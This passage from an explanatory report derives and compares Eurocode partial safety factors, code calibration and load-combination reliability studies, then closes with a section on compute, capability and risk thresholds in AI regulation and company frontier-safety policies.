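For concrete, the usual assumptions are 0.05 for the formula, 0.05 for the dimensions and 0.15 for the material:

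V_R = √(0.05² + 0.05² + 0.15²) = 0.166

γ = exp(3.04 × 0.166 − 1.645 × 0.15) = 1.29

Eurocode 2 uses a partial factor of 1.5 for concrete. It includes an extra factor of 1.15 because concrete tends to be weaker in the finished structure than in the test specimens, which builders pack and cure more carefully. Multiplying 1.29 by 1.15 gives about 1.5.

A concrete beam with little reinforcement fails when the steel yields, and one with a lot fails when the concrete crushes. *Partial safety factor format for the resistance of structural concrete* tested separate factors for steel and concrete on beams in bending and found satisfactory reliability whichever material governed the failure. Separate factors also followed the low end of the strength distribution better than a single factor on the whole resistance.

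### Factors for loads

The weight of a structure varies little and stays in place, so a normal distribution suits it. Its characteristic value is normally the average. With a V of 0.10,

γ = 1 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 0.10 = 1.27

Multiplying this by 1.05 to allow for errors in converting the weight into bending moments gives 1.33, close to the 1.35 that EN 1990 recommends. When the variable load leads, the weight is the secondary load and its sensitivity factor falls to 0.28, which gives a partial factor of 1.11, or 1.16 with the allowance. This is close to the 1.15 that BSI's recommendations use for weight in an alternative set of combinations when a variable load leads.

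Variable loads such as snow and wind are different because the designer cares about the largest value in fifty years. A Gumbel distribution describes such maxima, and it has a longer upper tail than a normal one. For a maximum with average μ and coefficient of variation V, Köhler gives the value that it stays below with probability p as

μ × [1 − 0.78 × V × (0.577 + ln(−ln p))]

The design load has a p of Φ(2.66) = 0.9961. For the characteristic load, p over fifty years is 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.364. With V = 0.20, the design load is 1.77μ and the characteristic load is 0.91μ. Dividing them gives

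γ = 1.77 / 0.91 = 1.95

With the recommended factor of 1.5, the load has a 5% chance of exceeding its design value in fifty years, about 14 times the method's target of 0.4%.

The next table repeats the four derivations for the fifty-year targets of the three consequence classes. The values for concrete and permanent load include the allowances of 1.15 and 1.05, respectively.

| Partial factor | β = 3.3 | β = 3.8 | β = 4.3 | Recommended value |
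|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing steel | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.15 |
| Concrete | 1.39 | 1.49 | 1.59 | 1.5 |
| Permanent load | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.37 | 1.35 |
| Variable load (Gumbel, V = 0.20) | 1.78 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.5 |

The partial factors change little when the target index changes. Raising the target from 3.8 to 4.3 makes the permitted failure probability more than eight times smaller but adds only 3% to the factor for steel and 10% to the factor for the variable load. A gap as large as the one between 1.95 and 1.5 therefore corresponds to a large difference in reliability.

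### The gap between 1.95 and 1.5

About two-thirds of the gap comes from the choice of distribution, since a normal distribution with the same V gives a factor of 1.65. BSI notes that the β values behind EN 1990 were based on normal distributions for variable loads "for simplicity", although extreme value distributions, which include the Gumbel, would be more appropriate. The rest of the gap depends on V. A factor of 1.5 would be right for a normal load with a V of about 0.16 or a Gumbel load with a V of about 0.11.

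The roof beam's load was normal with a V of 0.15, and a beam that just passed the check had a fifty-year β of 3.9. If the load is instead Gumbel with a V of 0.20 and the same mean, a beam that just passes has a β of about 2.6, or a failure probability of about 1 in 240. BSI says that designs using the recommended factors generally have a β above 3.8, but the beam with the Gumbel load falls well short of that.

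The factor of 1.5 did not come from this formula. BSI says that most of the factors in the Eurocodes rest mainly on calibration to a long experience of building tradition. The formula closely reproduces the factors for steel, concrete and permanent load, but someone who already knows the answer can choose plausible inputs that lead to it. For example, a V of 0.10 for permanent load and an allowance of 1.05 are reasonable, but so are slightly higher or lower values. The agreement shows that the traditional factors are compatible with a β of 3.8, but not that they follow from it.

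Some of the missing margin may come from other sources. If the snow map's "fifty-year" load actually has a 1% chance of being exceeded each year, the required factor falls from 1.95 to 1.74. It would fall to 1.5 only if the mapped load were exceeded about once in 290 years. Most members also carry permanent load, so the variable load is a smaller share of the total.

Factors can also make up for one another. For his 6-metre beam with a target β of 4.2, Köhler finds two sets that lead to exactly the same size of beam:

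| Set | Strength | Permanent load | Variable load |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.05 | 1.34 | 1.44 |
| Second | 1.18 | 1.10 | 1.31 |

The first set comes from fixing the strength factor at 1.05 and solving numerically for the other two, and the second comes from the exact sensitivity factors. Infinitely many other sets would work as well. A variable-load factor that looks too low could therefore be harmless if another factor were higher than necessary. In Eurocode 2, though, the factors for steel and concrete are almost exactly what the formula requires, so they can't compensate for a low load factor. A concrete roof under mostly variable load probably has a β below the target, unless its load is less variable than assumed here or the characteristic load is cautious. Finding out how far such shortfalls average out over a whole code would require calibration across many designs.

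### Adjusting a factor with better information

A factor depends on V, so an engineer who knows more about a particular structure could justify a lower factor. The 2004 edition of Eurocode 2 already allowed this for better quality control, measured dimensions, or tests on the concrete of an existing structure. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Reduced reinforcement through reduced material partial factors* recommends using lower factors to save steel and so reduce carbon emissions.

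Annex A of the 2023 edition, EN 1992-1-1:2023, extends the method to a wider set of conditions and covers precast members as well as new and existing members cast on site. Feiri, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete*, set out its formula:

γ = exp(0.8 × β × V_R) / μ_R

Here μ_R is the bias factor, the average resistance divided by the resistance the designer calculates from characteristic strengths and nominal dimensions. If the only bias is the gap between average and characteristic strength, μ_R equals exp(1.645 × V_f) and the formula is the same as before. The new version can also include other biases, such as bars that sit slightly too low on average or a design formula that tends to underestimate resistance.

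Feiri and colleagues list the inputs for shear in members without shear reinforcement, such as a flat slab that a column might punch through.

| Source of uncertainty | V | Bias factor |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete test specimens | 0.100 | 1.18 |
| Strength in the structure compared with the specimens | 0.120 | 0.95 |
| Depth to the reinforcement, for a depth of 200 mm | 0.050 | 0.95 |
| Error in the design formula | 0.107 | 1.10 |
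| Other sources | 0.046 | – |

The method divides the first two V values by 3, because shear strength grows only with the cube root of concrete strength. The combined V is 0.137 and the combined bias factor is 1.085, so

γ = exp(3.04 × 0.137) / 1.085 = 1.40

This is the reference value for shear in the 2023 code. A one-centimetre misplacement matters less in a thick slab, so Annex A reduces both the scatter and the bias of the depth for thicker slabs. For a depth of 500 mm, the formula gives 1.34.

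The error in the design formula accounts for about 60% of the variance in this example, so a more accurate formula can have a lower factor. *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas (2022)* compared two shear formulas with experiments. The optimal factor was 1.53 for a modified version of the Eurocode 2 formula then in force, and 1.36 for a more accurate formula from the Model Code 2010 of the International Federation for Structural Concrete (fib). At the same target reliability, the more accurate formula allowed design resistances about 13% larger on average. The study also found that the existing Eurocode 2 factor was about 20% too low for shear.

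The newer inputs can also be used to check the old derivation for concrete in compression. *Probability of fib Model Code 2020 resistance variables (2022)* lists a V of 0.10 for test specimens, 0.12 for the conversion to strength in the structure, 0.04 for the cross-section and 0.07 for the formula. The conversion has a bias of 0.95 and the formula one of 1.02. The Annex A formula then gives a V_R of 0.176, a μ_R of 1.14 and a factor of 1.49, the same as before. The old V of 0.15 for the material is close to 0.156, the combined V for test specimens and conversion. The old flat allowance of 1.15 for strength in the structure is now part of the statistics, where an engineer with test results from the actual structure can replace it.

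### Testing the Annex A formula

Feiri and colleagues compared the formula with three more exact methods by calculating β for a resistance that is the product of three normal variables and has a partial factor of 1.60. The first method is the longer procedure in Annex D of EN 1990, which Annex A simplifies. The other two are first-order reliability analysis and a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for the variables and counts the failures.

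| Method | β, first example | β, second example |
|---|---|---|
| Annex A | 4.29 | 4.98 |
| Annex D | 4.18 | 4.92 |
| First-order reliability method | 3.66 | 4.62 |
| Monte Carlo simulation | 3.57 | 4.56 |

Annex A gave the highest β both times, so it was the least conservative method. In the first example, its β of 4.29 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 112,000. The simulated β of 3.57 corresponds to about 1 in 5,600, which is 20 times higher. In the second example, the simulated probability was about 8 times higher than Annex A's. Feiri and colleagues conclude that the formula could lead to unsafe designs. They recommend it for preliminary assessments and prefer a full probabilistic analysis where accuracy matters.

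They trace the error to the way the method approximates the resistance, with a straight line through the average values of the variables. Failures happen far from the average, where a curved function may be far from that line. The choice of distribution probably matters at least as much. A product of lognormal variables is also lognormal, and the Annex D formula would be almost exact for it. The difference between 4.18 and 3.57 therefore comes mainly from assuming normal variables, which take very low values more often than lognormal ones. Annex A does not specify a distribution, so neither assumption contradicts it. For strengths that are close to lognormal, the test overstates the formula's error.

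The inputs can matter more than the method. In the second example, raising the V of the most important variable from 0.06 to 0.15 lowered β from 4.9–5.4 to 2.8–3.2, depending on the method. An engineer who claims a lower factor because of a low V therefore needs good evidence for that V.

### Lower factors for quality control

Quality control can reduce V by removing weak material before it reaches the building. Bakeer and Jäger (2025), in *Quality Control and Structural Reliability*, treat it as a filter. They use past data to set a range of possible averages and standard deviations for a material, then calculate the probability that a batch with each combination would pass the required tests. Batches with a low average or a lot of scatter are less likely to pass, so the accepted material has a smaller V than the material as produced.

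If a strength is lognormal and the target β is 3.8, the factor after quality control is the old factor divided by

r = exp(1.4 × ΔV)

where ΔV is the reduction in V. The 1.4 is 0.8 × 3.8 − 1.645, rounded. Reducing V from 0.20 to 0.15 therefore lowers the factor by about 7%.

Their example is a masonry wall 3.3 metres high and 24 centimetres thick, with a partial factor of 1.5. They apply two rounds of control to the blocks, the mortar and the building work. For the building work, they check how far the wall deviates from its intended line, because deviation makes the load act off-centre.

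| Source of variation | Effect on the wall of a 1% change | V before | V after one round | V after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the blocks | 0.585% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Strength of the mortar | 0.162% | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Off-centre load | 0.275% | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The V of the whole wall falls from 0.200 to 0.165 after the first round and 0.151 after the second, and the partial factor falls from 1.5 to 1.43 and then 1.40. With a more cautious estimate of V, from the upper end of its likely range, the factor after two rounds is 1.38, because the starting V is also higher. Two rounds of control on the blocks alone reduce the factor to 1.45, and two on the building work alone reduce it to 1.46. Controlling the mortar has almost no effect, since the strength of the wall hardly depends on the mortar.

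These figures come from a simulation whose starting statistics carry the weight of only six observations. They may also count the benefit of the same tests twice. The blocks in the example must pass the tests in the European product standard before anyone can use them, and the factor of 1.5 comes from experience with walls made of tested blocks, so it may already include some of that benefit.

BSI avoids this problem by allowing a lower resistance factor only when the inspection class or the requirements are stricter than standard. It describes the reduction as compensation that keeps the reliability level the same. An engineer who pays for extra inspection can therefore use less material, and the building should be no more likely to fail, provided the inspection takes place and works as well as the calculation assumes.

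## Calibrating a whole code and the reliability it delivers

The design value method produces a separate factor for each kind of load or material. A code then applies the same few factors to every floor, roof, wall and foundation, so some designs are safer than the target and others less safe. Calibrating the code means searching for the factors that keep these differences small.

### Why one set of factors gives uneven reliability

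In each of two example roof beams, the average weight and the average heaviest snow in fifty years together produce a bending moment of 100 kNm. Weight contributes 80 kNm and snow 20 in the heavy roof, while weight contributes 20 and snow 80 in the light roof. Weight, snow and the beam's resistance are assumed to follow normal distributions, with coefficients of variation V of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.10 respectively. The characteristic weight is then the average weight, and the characteristic snow effect is 0.913 times the average fifty-year maximum.

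With EN 1990's factors of 1.35 and 1.5, the design load effect for the heavy roof is

1.35 × 80 + 1.5 × 0.913 × 20 = 135.4 kNm

If the factor on resistance is 1.15, the weakest beam that passes the check has an average resistance of 186.4 kNm, and

β = (186.4 − 100) / √(18.6² + 8² + 5²) = 4.1

The light roof needs almost the same beam, with an average resistance of 188.0 kNm, but its β is only 3.2, so it is nearly forty times as likely to fail. In this example, snow is two and a half times as variable as weight, but its factor is only slightly higher.

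Two factors, 1.19 on weight and 1.77 on snow, are enough to give both roofs the target β of 3.8. But with these factors, a third roof, with a moment of 50 kNm from each load, has a β above the target.

| Roof | Weight and snow (kNm) | β with factors 1.35 and 1.5 | β with factors 1.19 and 1.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 80 and 20 | 4.13 | 3.79 |
| Even | 50 and 50 | 3.78 | 3.96 |
| Light | 20 and 80 | 3.20 | 3.80 |

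No pair of factors brings all three roofs to a reliability index of 3.8. The check adds the margins for weight and snow, but the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two uncertainties, which is smaller than their sum. A roof that carries both loads equally therefore has more margin than necessary. A real code also has to use the same load factors for steel, concrete and timber, even though their strengths vary by different amounts.

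### The calibration procedure

Because an exact match is impossible, a committee needs a way to choose the best compromise. Faber and Sørensen set one out in *Reliability based code calibration*, along with CodeCal, the procedure the JCSS recommends for applying it. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) reports that Faber and Sørensen's approach became the basis for the corresponding part of ISO 2394.

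*Optimal, reliability-based code calibration* (Sørensen, 2002) describes the seven steps of the procedure in detail. The committee first decides which kinds of structure and failure the code will cover. It then chooses the target β, either from published recommendations or from the reliability of designs under an older code. In the third step it decides how many factors the code will have and whether, for example, the load factors may differ between materials. Using more factors makes a code more economical but harder to use.

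The fourth step is the most laborious. The committee lists typical design situations, writes a limit state function for each, chooses probability distributions for the loads and strengths, and estimates how often each situation occurs in practice. In the fifth step it chooses a measure of how close the results are to the target. The usual measure is

W(γ) = Σ wⱼ × (βⱼ(γ) − βt)²

where γ stands for the whole set of partial factors, βⱼ(γ) is the reliability index of design situation j when an engineer designs it with those factors, βt is the target and wⱼ is the weight of the situation. The weights add up to 1.

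In the sixth step, a computer searches for the factors that minimize W. For each trial set of factors, it sizes every member in the list to just pass the check, calculates the member's β, and adds up the weighted squared distances.

The weights can matter a great deal, because a rare design hardly affects the sum and can end up well below the target. Suppose the committee in the roof example keeps 1.35 for weight and may change only the snow factor. If heavy and light roofs have equal weights, W is smallest with a snow factor of about 1.67, which gives the heavy roof a β of 4.26 and the light one 3.66. If nine roofs in ten are heavy, the best snow factor falls to about 1.45 and the light roof's β drops to 3.05, or 1 failure in 870 over fifty years, about sixteen times what the target allows.

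The measure also gives equal weight to equal deviations above and below the target β. Around a target of 3.8, a shortfall of 0.3 adds about 16 failures per 100,000 members over fifty years, while an excess of 0.3 prevents only about 5. As remedies, Sørensen mentions measuring the distance in failure probabilities, giving extra weight to values below the target, or setting a minimum β for every situation.

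The most complete alternative drops the target and uses the cost optimisation described earlier to choose the partial factors directly. This requires a cost of failure for every design situation, whereas the squared-distance method requires only a target.

Some early calibrations compared designs instead of reliabilities, minimising the difference between the size a member should have and the size the trial factors gave it. For a β of 3.8, the heavy beam in the roof example is 6% stronger than it needs to be and the light beam is 11% too weak. *Comparison of reliability- and design-based code calibrations* (2021), from ETH Zurich, suggests that working with β probably gives more accurate results if the aim is to minimise the cost to society, but takes far more computing time.

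The seventh step is verification. Sørensen treats the computed factors as a first guess, which the committee adjusts based on engineering judgement and tradition. He also warns that combining some traditional factors with calculated ones can cause problems, because the two sets may rest on different assumptions.

His own example covers 54 equally weighted situations, combining three materials, two types of variable load and nine proportions of permanent to variable load. For a target of 3.8, the best factors are 1.11 for steel, 1.21 for concrete and 1.27 for timber, with 1.39 for environmental loads such as snow and 1.24 for imposed loads such as people and furniture. Raising the target to 4.8 mainly increases the factors for the most variable quantities. The environmental factor rises from 1.39 to 1.83, but the steel factor rises only from 1.11 to 1.16.

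### Three rules for combining loads

The reliability that the Eurocodes deliver depends on which load combination rule a country uses. EN 1990 offers three, and each national standards body chooses among them. For one permanent and one variable load, the rules work as follows.

The full-sum rule, expression 8.12 in the new edition, multiplies the permanent load by 1.35 and the variable load by 1.5 and adds them. Under the paired rule, 8.13, the designer calculates two sums and uses the larger. The first sum has the permanent load at its full factor and a reduced variable load, and the second has the variable load at its full factor and the permanent load multiplied by 0.85 × 1.35, or about 1.15. The reduced paired rule, 8.14, is the same except that the first sum leaves out the variable load.

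The table gives the design load effect for two roofs, using the recommended reduction of 0.5 for snow.

| Rule | Weight 40 kNm, snow 30 kNm | Weight 80 kNm, snow 10 kNm |
|---|---|---|
| Full-sum | 99 | 123 |
| Paired | 91 | 116 |
| Reduced paired | 91 | 108 |

Croce, Formichi and Landi review the arguments for each in *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990*. Supporters of the paired rule say it makes β more even across different proportions of load. An argument for the full-sum rule is that a heavy structure carries its main load all the time and so needs its minimum reliability throughout its life, while a light roof needs it only on the few days of deep snow. Croce and colleagues see only economic arguments for the reduced paired rule and consider them very weak, because the rule lowers β unacceptably where permanent load dominates.

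National bodies have not agreed either. Of the 24 national annexes the three engineers examined, 13 adopted the full-sum rule, 5 adopted the paired rule, 5 let the designer choose between those two, and 1 adopted the reduced paired rule.

### The reliability of 810 designs

Köhler and colleagues calculated the reliability that each of 810 design equations delivers with the recommended factors. The equations cover nine failure modes: bending in steel, concrete, glued laminated timber, solid timber and aluminium; compression in concrete; failure of masonry; and failure of pile and shallow foundations. Each mode appears with wind, snow or imposed load and with a range of ratios of permanent to variable load.

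The weights reflect how common each type of member is. Concrete in bending counts for 40% of the total, steel for 17%, and concrete in compression and masonry for 12% each. Solid timber and aluminium count for less than 2% each. The probability distributions come from the group that prepared the JRC's report on the reliability background of the Eurocodes. The material factors stayed at their existing values throughout.

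| Rule | Weighted average β (50 years) | Unweighted average β | Standard deviation of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sum | 3.74 | 3.65 | 0.46 |
| Paired | 3.51 | 3.43 | 0.39 |
| Reduced paired | 3.48 | 3.41 | 0.37 |

The full-sum rule comes close to the target of 3.8. The other two fall clearly short but give more even results. Under the full-sum rule, the β of individual designs ranges from 2.4 to 4.5, which corresponds to failure probabilities from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 290,000 over fifty years. Two engineers can therefore follow the same code correctly and produce members whose calculated risks differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

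When β varies between designs, its average understates the risk, because the weakest designs contribute most of the failures. An average β of 3.74 corresponds to about 9 failures per 100,000 members. If the β values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.46, however, the average failure probability is about 34 per 100,000, which corresponds to a β of 3.4. The same calculation gives about 54 and 55 failures per 100,000 for the two paired rules. The full-sum rule therefore still has the lowest average risk, even though its β values vary the most.

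Köhler and colleagues then calibrated new load factors for the full-sum rule by minimising the weighted squared distance from the target. They allowed a separate factor for each type of variable load.

| Load | Recommended factor | Calibrated factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Wind | 1.5 | 1.94 |
| Snow | 1.5 | 2.35 |
| Imposed | 1.5 | 1.60 |

The standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24. If the average β stayed at 3.74, this alone would cut the average failure probability from about 34 to about 14 per 100,000. Most of the remaining variation is between materials, because the calibration did not change the material factors.

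The 2020 edition of the fib Model Code uses different partial factors for different types of load. *Investigating calibration potential of load partial factors in fib Model Code 2020* (2025) found that this makes reliability more even. Its results support the code's factors for variable loads and suggest that the factors for permanent loads could be improved.

Köhler and colleagues see uneven reliability mainly as a waste of material. A member with a β of 4.5 contains steel or concrete that would do more good in a member with a β of 2.4. In *Sustainability potential of safe structures*, his slides for the JCSS's fiftieth anniversary, Köhler (2024) attributes more than a fifth of human-caused greenhouse gas emissions worldwide to construction.

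### National choices

Countries choose their own factors, loads and combination rule. Markova, Sousa and colleagues calculated the resulting reliability for 20 European countries in *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*, a study for the JRC. They considered beams, columns, slabs, ties and walls in concrete, steel, timber, masonry and steel-concrete composite, under the imposed loads of homes, offices, schools, theatres, sports halls and shops.

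For a typical proportion of variable load, β ranged from 2.9, for a composite slab in a Latvian theatre or church, to 6.8, for a masonry wall in a British sports facility. These values correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 540 and 1 in 190 billion, though the second figure has no practical meaning.

The most common kinds of building met the recommended targets. The shortfalls were mostly in composite, steel and timber members in places where crowds gather, especially under the paired rule. Failures there would probably kill the most people. One cause was that EN 1991, the Eurocode for loads, recommends a range of load values for each type of room and lets countries choose within it. Composite, steel and timber members designed for the lowest permitted load commonly fell below the target under either form of the paired rule. Markova and colleagues recommend that CEN narrow the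 ranges.

They still conclude that reliability is generally good, partly because a whole structure is normally more reliable than any one of its members. That argument is reasonable for a frame that can share loads, but not for a structure like the Maastricht balconies.

### Hidden safety

All these calculations depend on how well the code's characteristic loads match real ones. If a snow map gives a fifty-year load higher than the local weather records support, every roof designed with it has extra strength that no partial factor accounts for, which engineers call hidden safety.

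Formichi, Landi and Croce (2023), in *Calibration of partial factors for actions in the Eurocodes*, compared the loads in Germany's national annex with values calculated from weather service data. On average, the calculated load was 71% of the annex load for snow and 83% for wind. The ratios vary from place to place, with a coefficient of variation of 0.17 for snow and 0.27 for wind.

Formichi and colleagues (2025) then calculated β for steel, concrete, timber and masonry members under the full-sum rule. The weighted average was 3.82 when they ignored the cautious maps, 3.90 when they let the ratio vary between places, and 3.98 when they used the average ratio everywhere. They conclude that the Eurocodes meet their targets once the maps are taken into account. A committee that overlooked the maps would raise the factors unnecessarily, and buildings would use more material.

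Hidden safety varies from place to place, though. If the ratios follow lognormal distributions, as Formichi and colleagues assume, the real load exceeds the mapped one in about 2% of places for snow and about 20% for wind. Buildings in those places don't have the hidden safety that the average β includes.

An engineer can also lose hidden safety by using a better model. In *Hidden safety in structural design codes*, Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub (2022) studied the Eurocode's wind load, which is the product of four numbers: the wind pressure in open country, an exposure coefficient for height and terrain, a force coefficient for the building's shape, and a structural factor for gusts and vibration. They estimated how much the code overstates each number, then calculated what happens if engineers replace the code's values with site measurements or wind tunnel tests.

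| Number replaced | Correct value relative to the code's, on average | Required strength relative to the code's | Failure probability relative to the code's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind pressure | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| Exposure coefficient | 0.8 | 0.84 | 3.05 |
| Force coefficient | 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Structural factor | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| All four | 0.58 | 0.62 | 4.22 |

Better information removes the code's cautious bias, which makes failure more likely, and reduces the error at each site, which makes failure less likely. For wind pressure these effects nearly cancel, because the code's error varies a lot from place to place and local measurements remove most of that variation. For the exposure coefficient the bias is just as large but the variation is smaller, so replacing the code's value triples the failure probability. Replacing all four code values makes the calculation more accurate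 but also makes the building four times as likely to fail.

Teichgräber and colleagues restore the original safety level by multiplying the wind factor by an extra 1.20, from 1.5 to 1.8. Even then, the required strength averages only 70% of the original, because strength goes where the wind is actually strong. They warn that the extra factor is sensitive to their estimates of the code's bias, which rest partly on expert judgement.

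Earlier calibrations could ignore hidden safety because they took their target from existing codes, so the missing margin cancelled out like other errors in the statistics. It no longer cancels out when a committee compares the calculated β with a target from another source, or when designers start to use different models.

### Why the studies disagree on the average

With the full-sum rule and no allowance for the maps, Köhler and colleagues found an average β of 3.74, and Formichi and colleagues found 3.82. Including the maps widens the gap, and the failure probability at β = 3.98 is less than 40% of that at 3.74. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (*Hormigón y Acero*, 2025) reports that a considerable share of designs fell below the target, even though the averages were generally above it.

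One difference is the assumed strength of reinforcing steel. Köhler and colleagues set its characteristic strength at 0.928 of the average, which is the 5% fractile. Formichi and colleagues used 0.85, because tests on Italian bars with a specified strength of 450 MPa gave an average of 528 MPa. For the same beam, the second assumption gives about 9% more strength than the first. If the ratio of strength to load has a scatter of about 20%, this adds roughly 0.4 to the beam's β. Since concrete beams make up nearly half of Formichi and colleagues' list, the assumption could raise their average β by about 0.2. That is more than the gap between 3.74 and 3.82, so some of their other assumptions must lower it.

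The lists of designs also differ. Köhler and colleagues include foundations, which make up 12% of their total, while Formichi and colleagues leave them out. Formichi and colleagues assume, based on engineering judgement, that imposed load governs 60% of designs, wind 30% and snow 10%. They expect the share for snow to differ in colder or warmer climates. A country with more snow-governed roofs would have a lower average reliability under the same code, because the recommended factor for snow is the furthest from its calibrated value.

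The JRC study of national choices covers only imposed loads, so its results don't reflect the weak performance of light roofs under snow or the hidden safety in climate maps.

Köhler and colleagues consider the spread of the β values more trustworthy than their average. A wrong assumption about, say, the error in load calculations shifts most of the values in the same direction, so it changes the average more than the differences between designs. All the studies found a wide spread, but whether the average is above or below 3.8 depends on assumptions that experts can reasonably dispute.

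### Why the factors hardly changed

The second-generation Eurocodes largely keep the three load combination rules, and these studies still use the partial factors of 1.35 and 1.5 as their reference. The calibrations suggest quite different values, but there are several arguments for keeping the existing ones.

First, many sets of factors do almost equally well. Formichi and colleagues found a wide, flat region around the minimum of W, so a small change in the assumed distributions can change the best set considerably. When both factors were free to vary, their calibration gave 1.10 for permanent load and between 1.63 and 1.76 for all variable loads together, depending on the treatment of the maps. When they fixed the permanent factor at 1.35, the best variable factor was between 1.47 and 1.57. The traditional 1.5 is therefore close to the best choice if the permanent factor stays at 1.35.

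They also doubt that engineers would accept a permanent-load factor as low as 1.10. Nearly all of that 10% margin would cover errors in calculating load effects, leaving almost nothing for a floor slightly heavier than the drawings show. Ellingwood and his colleagues met the same problem in 1980 and kept the permanent-load factor at 1.2. With that value, Formichi and colleagues' best variable-load factor is between 1.55 and 1.66.

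A change would also shift costs between types of building. For a roof with characteristic moments of 40 kNm from weight and 30 kNm from snow, the factors that Köhler and colleagues calibrated raise the design load effect from 99 to 118 kNm, or 19%. For a floor with 60 kNm from weight and 40 kNm from imposed load, they lower it from 141 to 135 kNm, or 4%. Builders of light roofs would pay noticeably more. The saving on each floor would be small, but it might add up to a lot of concrete. Köhler points out in his 2024 slides that any change to rules this widely used has a large impact.

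The last argument is the safety record. Köhler and colleagues note that countries have used the first-generation Eurocodes for roughly 20 years, with different combination rules, and that nobody has reported higher failure rates as a result. They conclude that people seem to find the performance acceptable, and advise caution about the gap between their averages and the target.

However, this difference would be hard to see. On the figures above, about 14 of 100,000 members would fail over 20 years under the full-sum rule and 22 under the reduced paired rule. Eight extra failures could easily go unnoticed when some collapses are never reported and human error causes failures of its own.

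## Numerical risk limits in AI law and company policy

Like structural codes, the rules for general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, contain numbers. As of late 2026, these numbers mostly measure how much computing went into a model or how many people a disaster would kill, rather than how often a failure may happen. Numerical failure rates do apply to some AI components in cars, aircraft and industrial machinery, because those fields have their own safety targets.

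### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

AI rules use thresholds, predefined values above which a developer must take extra safety measures. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish thresholds by what they measure: the computing power used in training, what the model can do, or the estimated risk of harm.

The best-known compute threshold is in Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise. Providers of such models have stricter duties, including testing the models and reducing their risks. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach the threshold in about 12 days. A developer can calculate before training whether a model will cross the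 threshold. But two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in how much information about viruses they can provide, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute only as a first filter.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds based on what a model can do. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a model at either level, and also while it develops a Critical model.

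A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself, as a target reliability index does for a given consequence class. Koessler and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The Dutch limit for structures, 1 in 100,000, lies between the two.

No AI developer, regulator or research institute appears to have adopted a maximum probability of severe harm from a general-purpose model. The closest thing in Koessler and colleagues' paper is an illustration in which a company accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon when it releases a model. They don't recommend that figure as a limit.

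At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other factors, and companies have mostly used capabilities. METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve company policies in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

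Koessler and colleagues suggest using a risk threshold to set the capability threshold. Suppose that twenty groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and that a regulator allows AI to add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly total. The total without AI is

20 × 0.0001 = 0.002

so AI may raise it to 0.003, which means that each group's chance may rise to 1.5 in 10,000. The capability threshold is then the level of skill at which a model would help a group that much. If safeguards keep nine groups in ten from using the model, the tenth group's chance could rise to 6 in 10,000 within the same limit, and the company could release a more capable model.

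The calculation resembles deriving a partial factor from a target index, but every input is a guess. Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates highly unreliable, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

### Risk tiers under the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act mentions probability but sets no numerical limit. Article 56(2)(d) calls for measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks, and Article 9(5), which covers AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring, requires only that the remaining risk be judged acceptable.

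Companies can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk in terms of model capabilities, and may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached. Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can do so in words. A company can therefore follow the Code without stating a maximum probability of harm.

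OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows what this produces. It covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For weapons it has three tiers:

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers little more than a search engine, or gives minor help to experts |
| 2 | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
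| 3 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |

The tiers rank models by danger but do not specify how much more dangerous each tier is than the one below. Neighbouring consequence classes in EN 1990 differ by about a factor of ten in permitted failure probability, but nobody can say whether a Tier 3 model is ten times or ten thousand times more likely to cause a disaster than a Tier 2 model.

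Before deployment, OpenAI runs tests that approximate the dangerous skill. A low enough score can help rule out that the model has reached a tier. Experts investigate further if the score is high, since that alone does not prove the model has reached the tier, and the decision rests on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm for every category except manipulation, where its methods are at an early stage. It deploys a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable with "appropriate safety margins".

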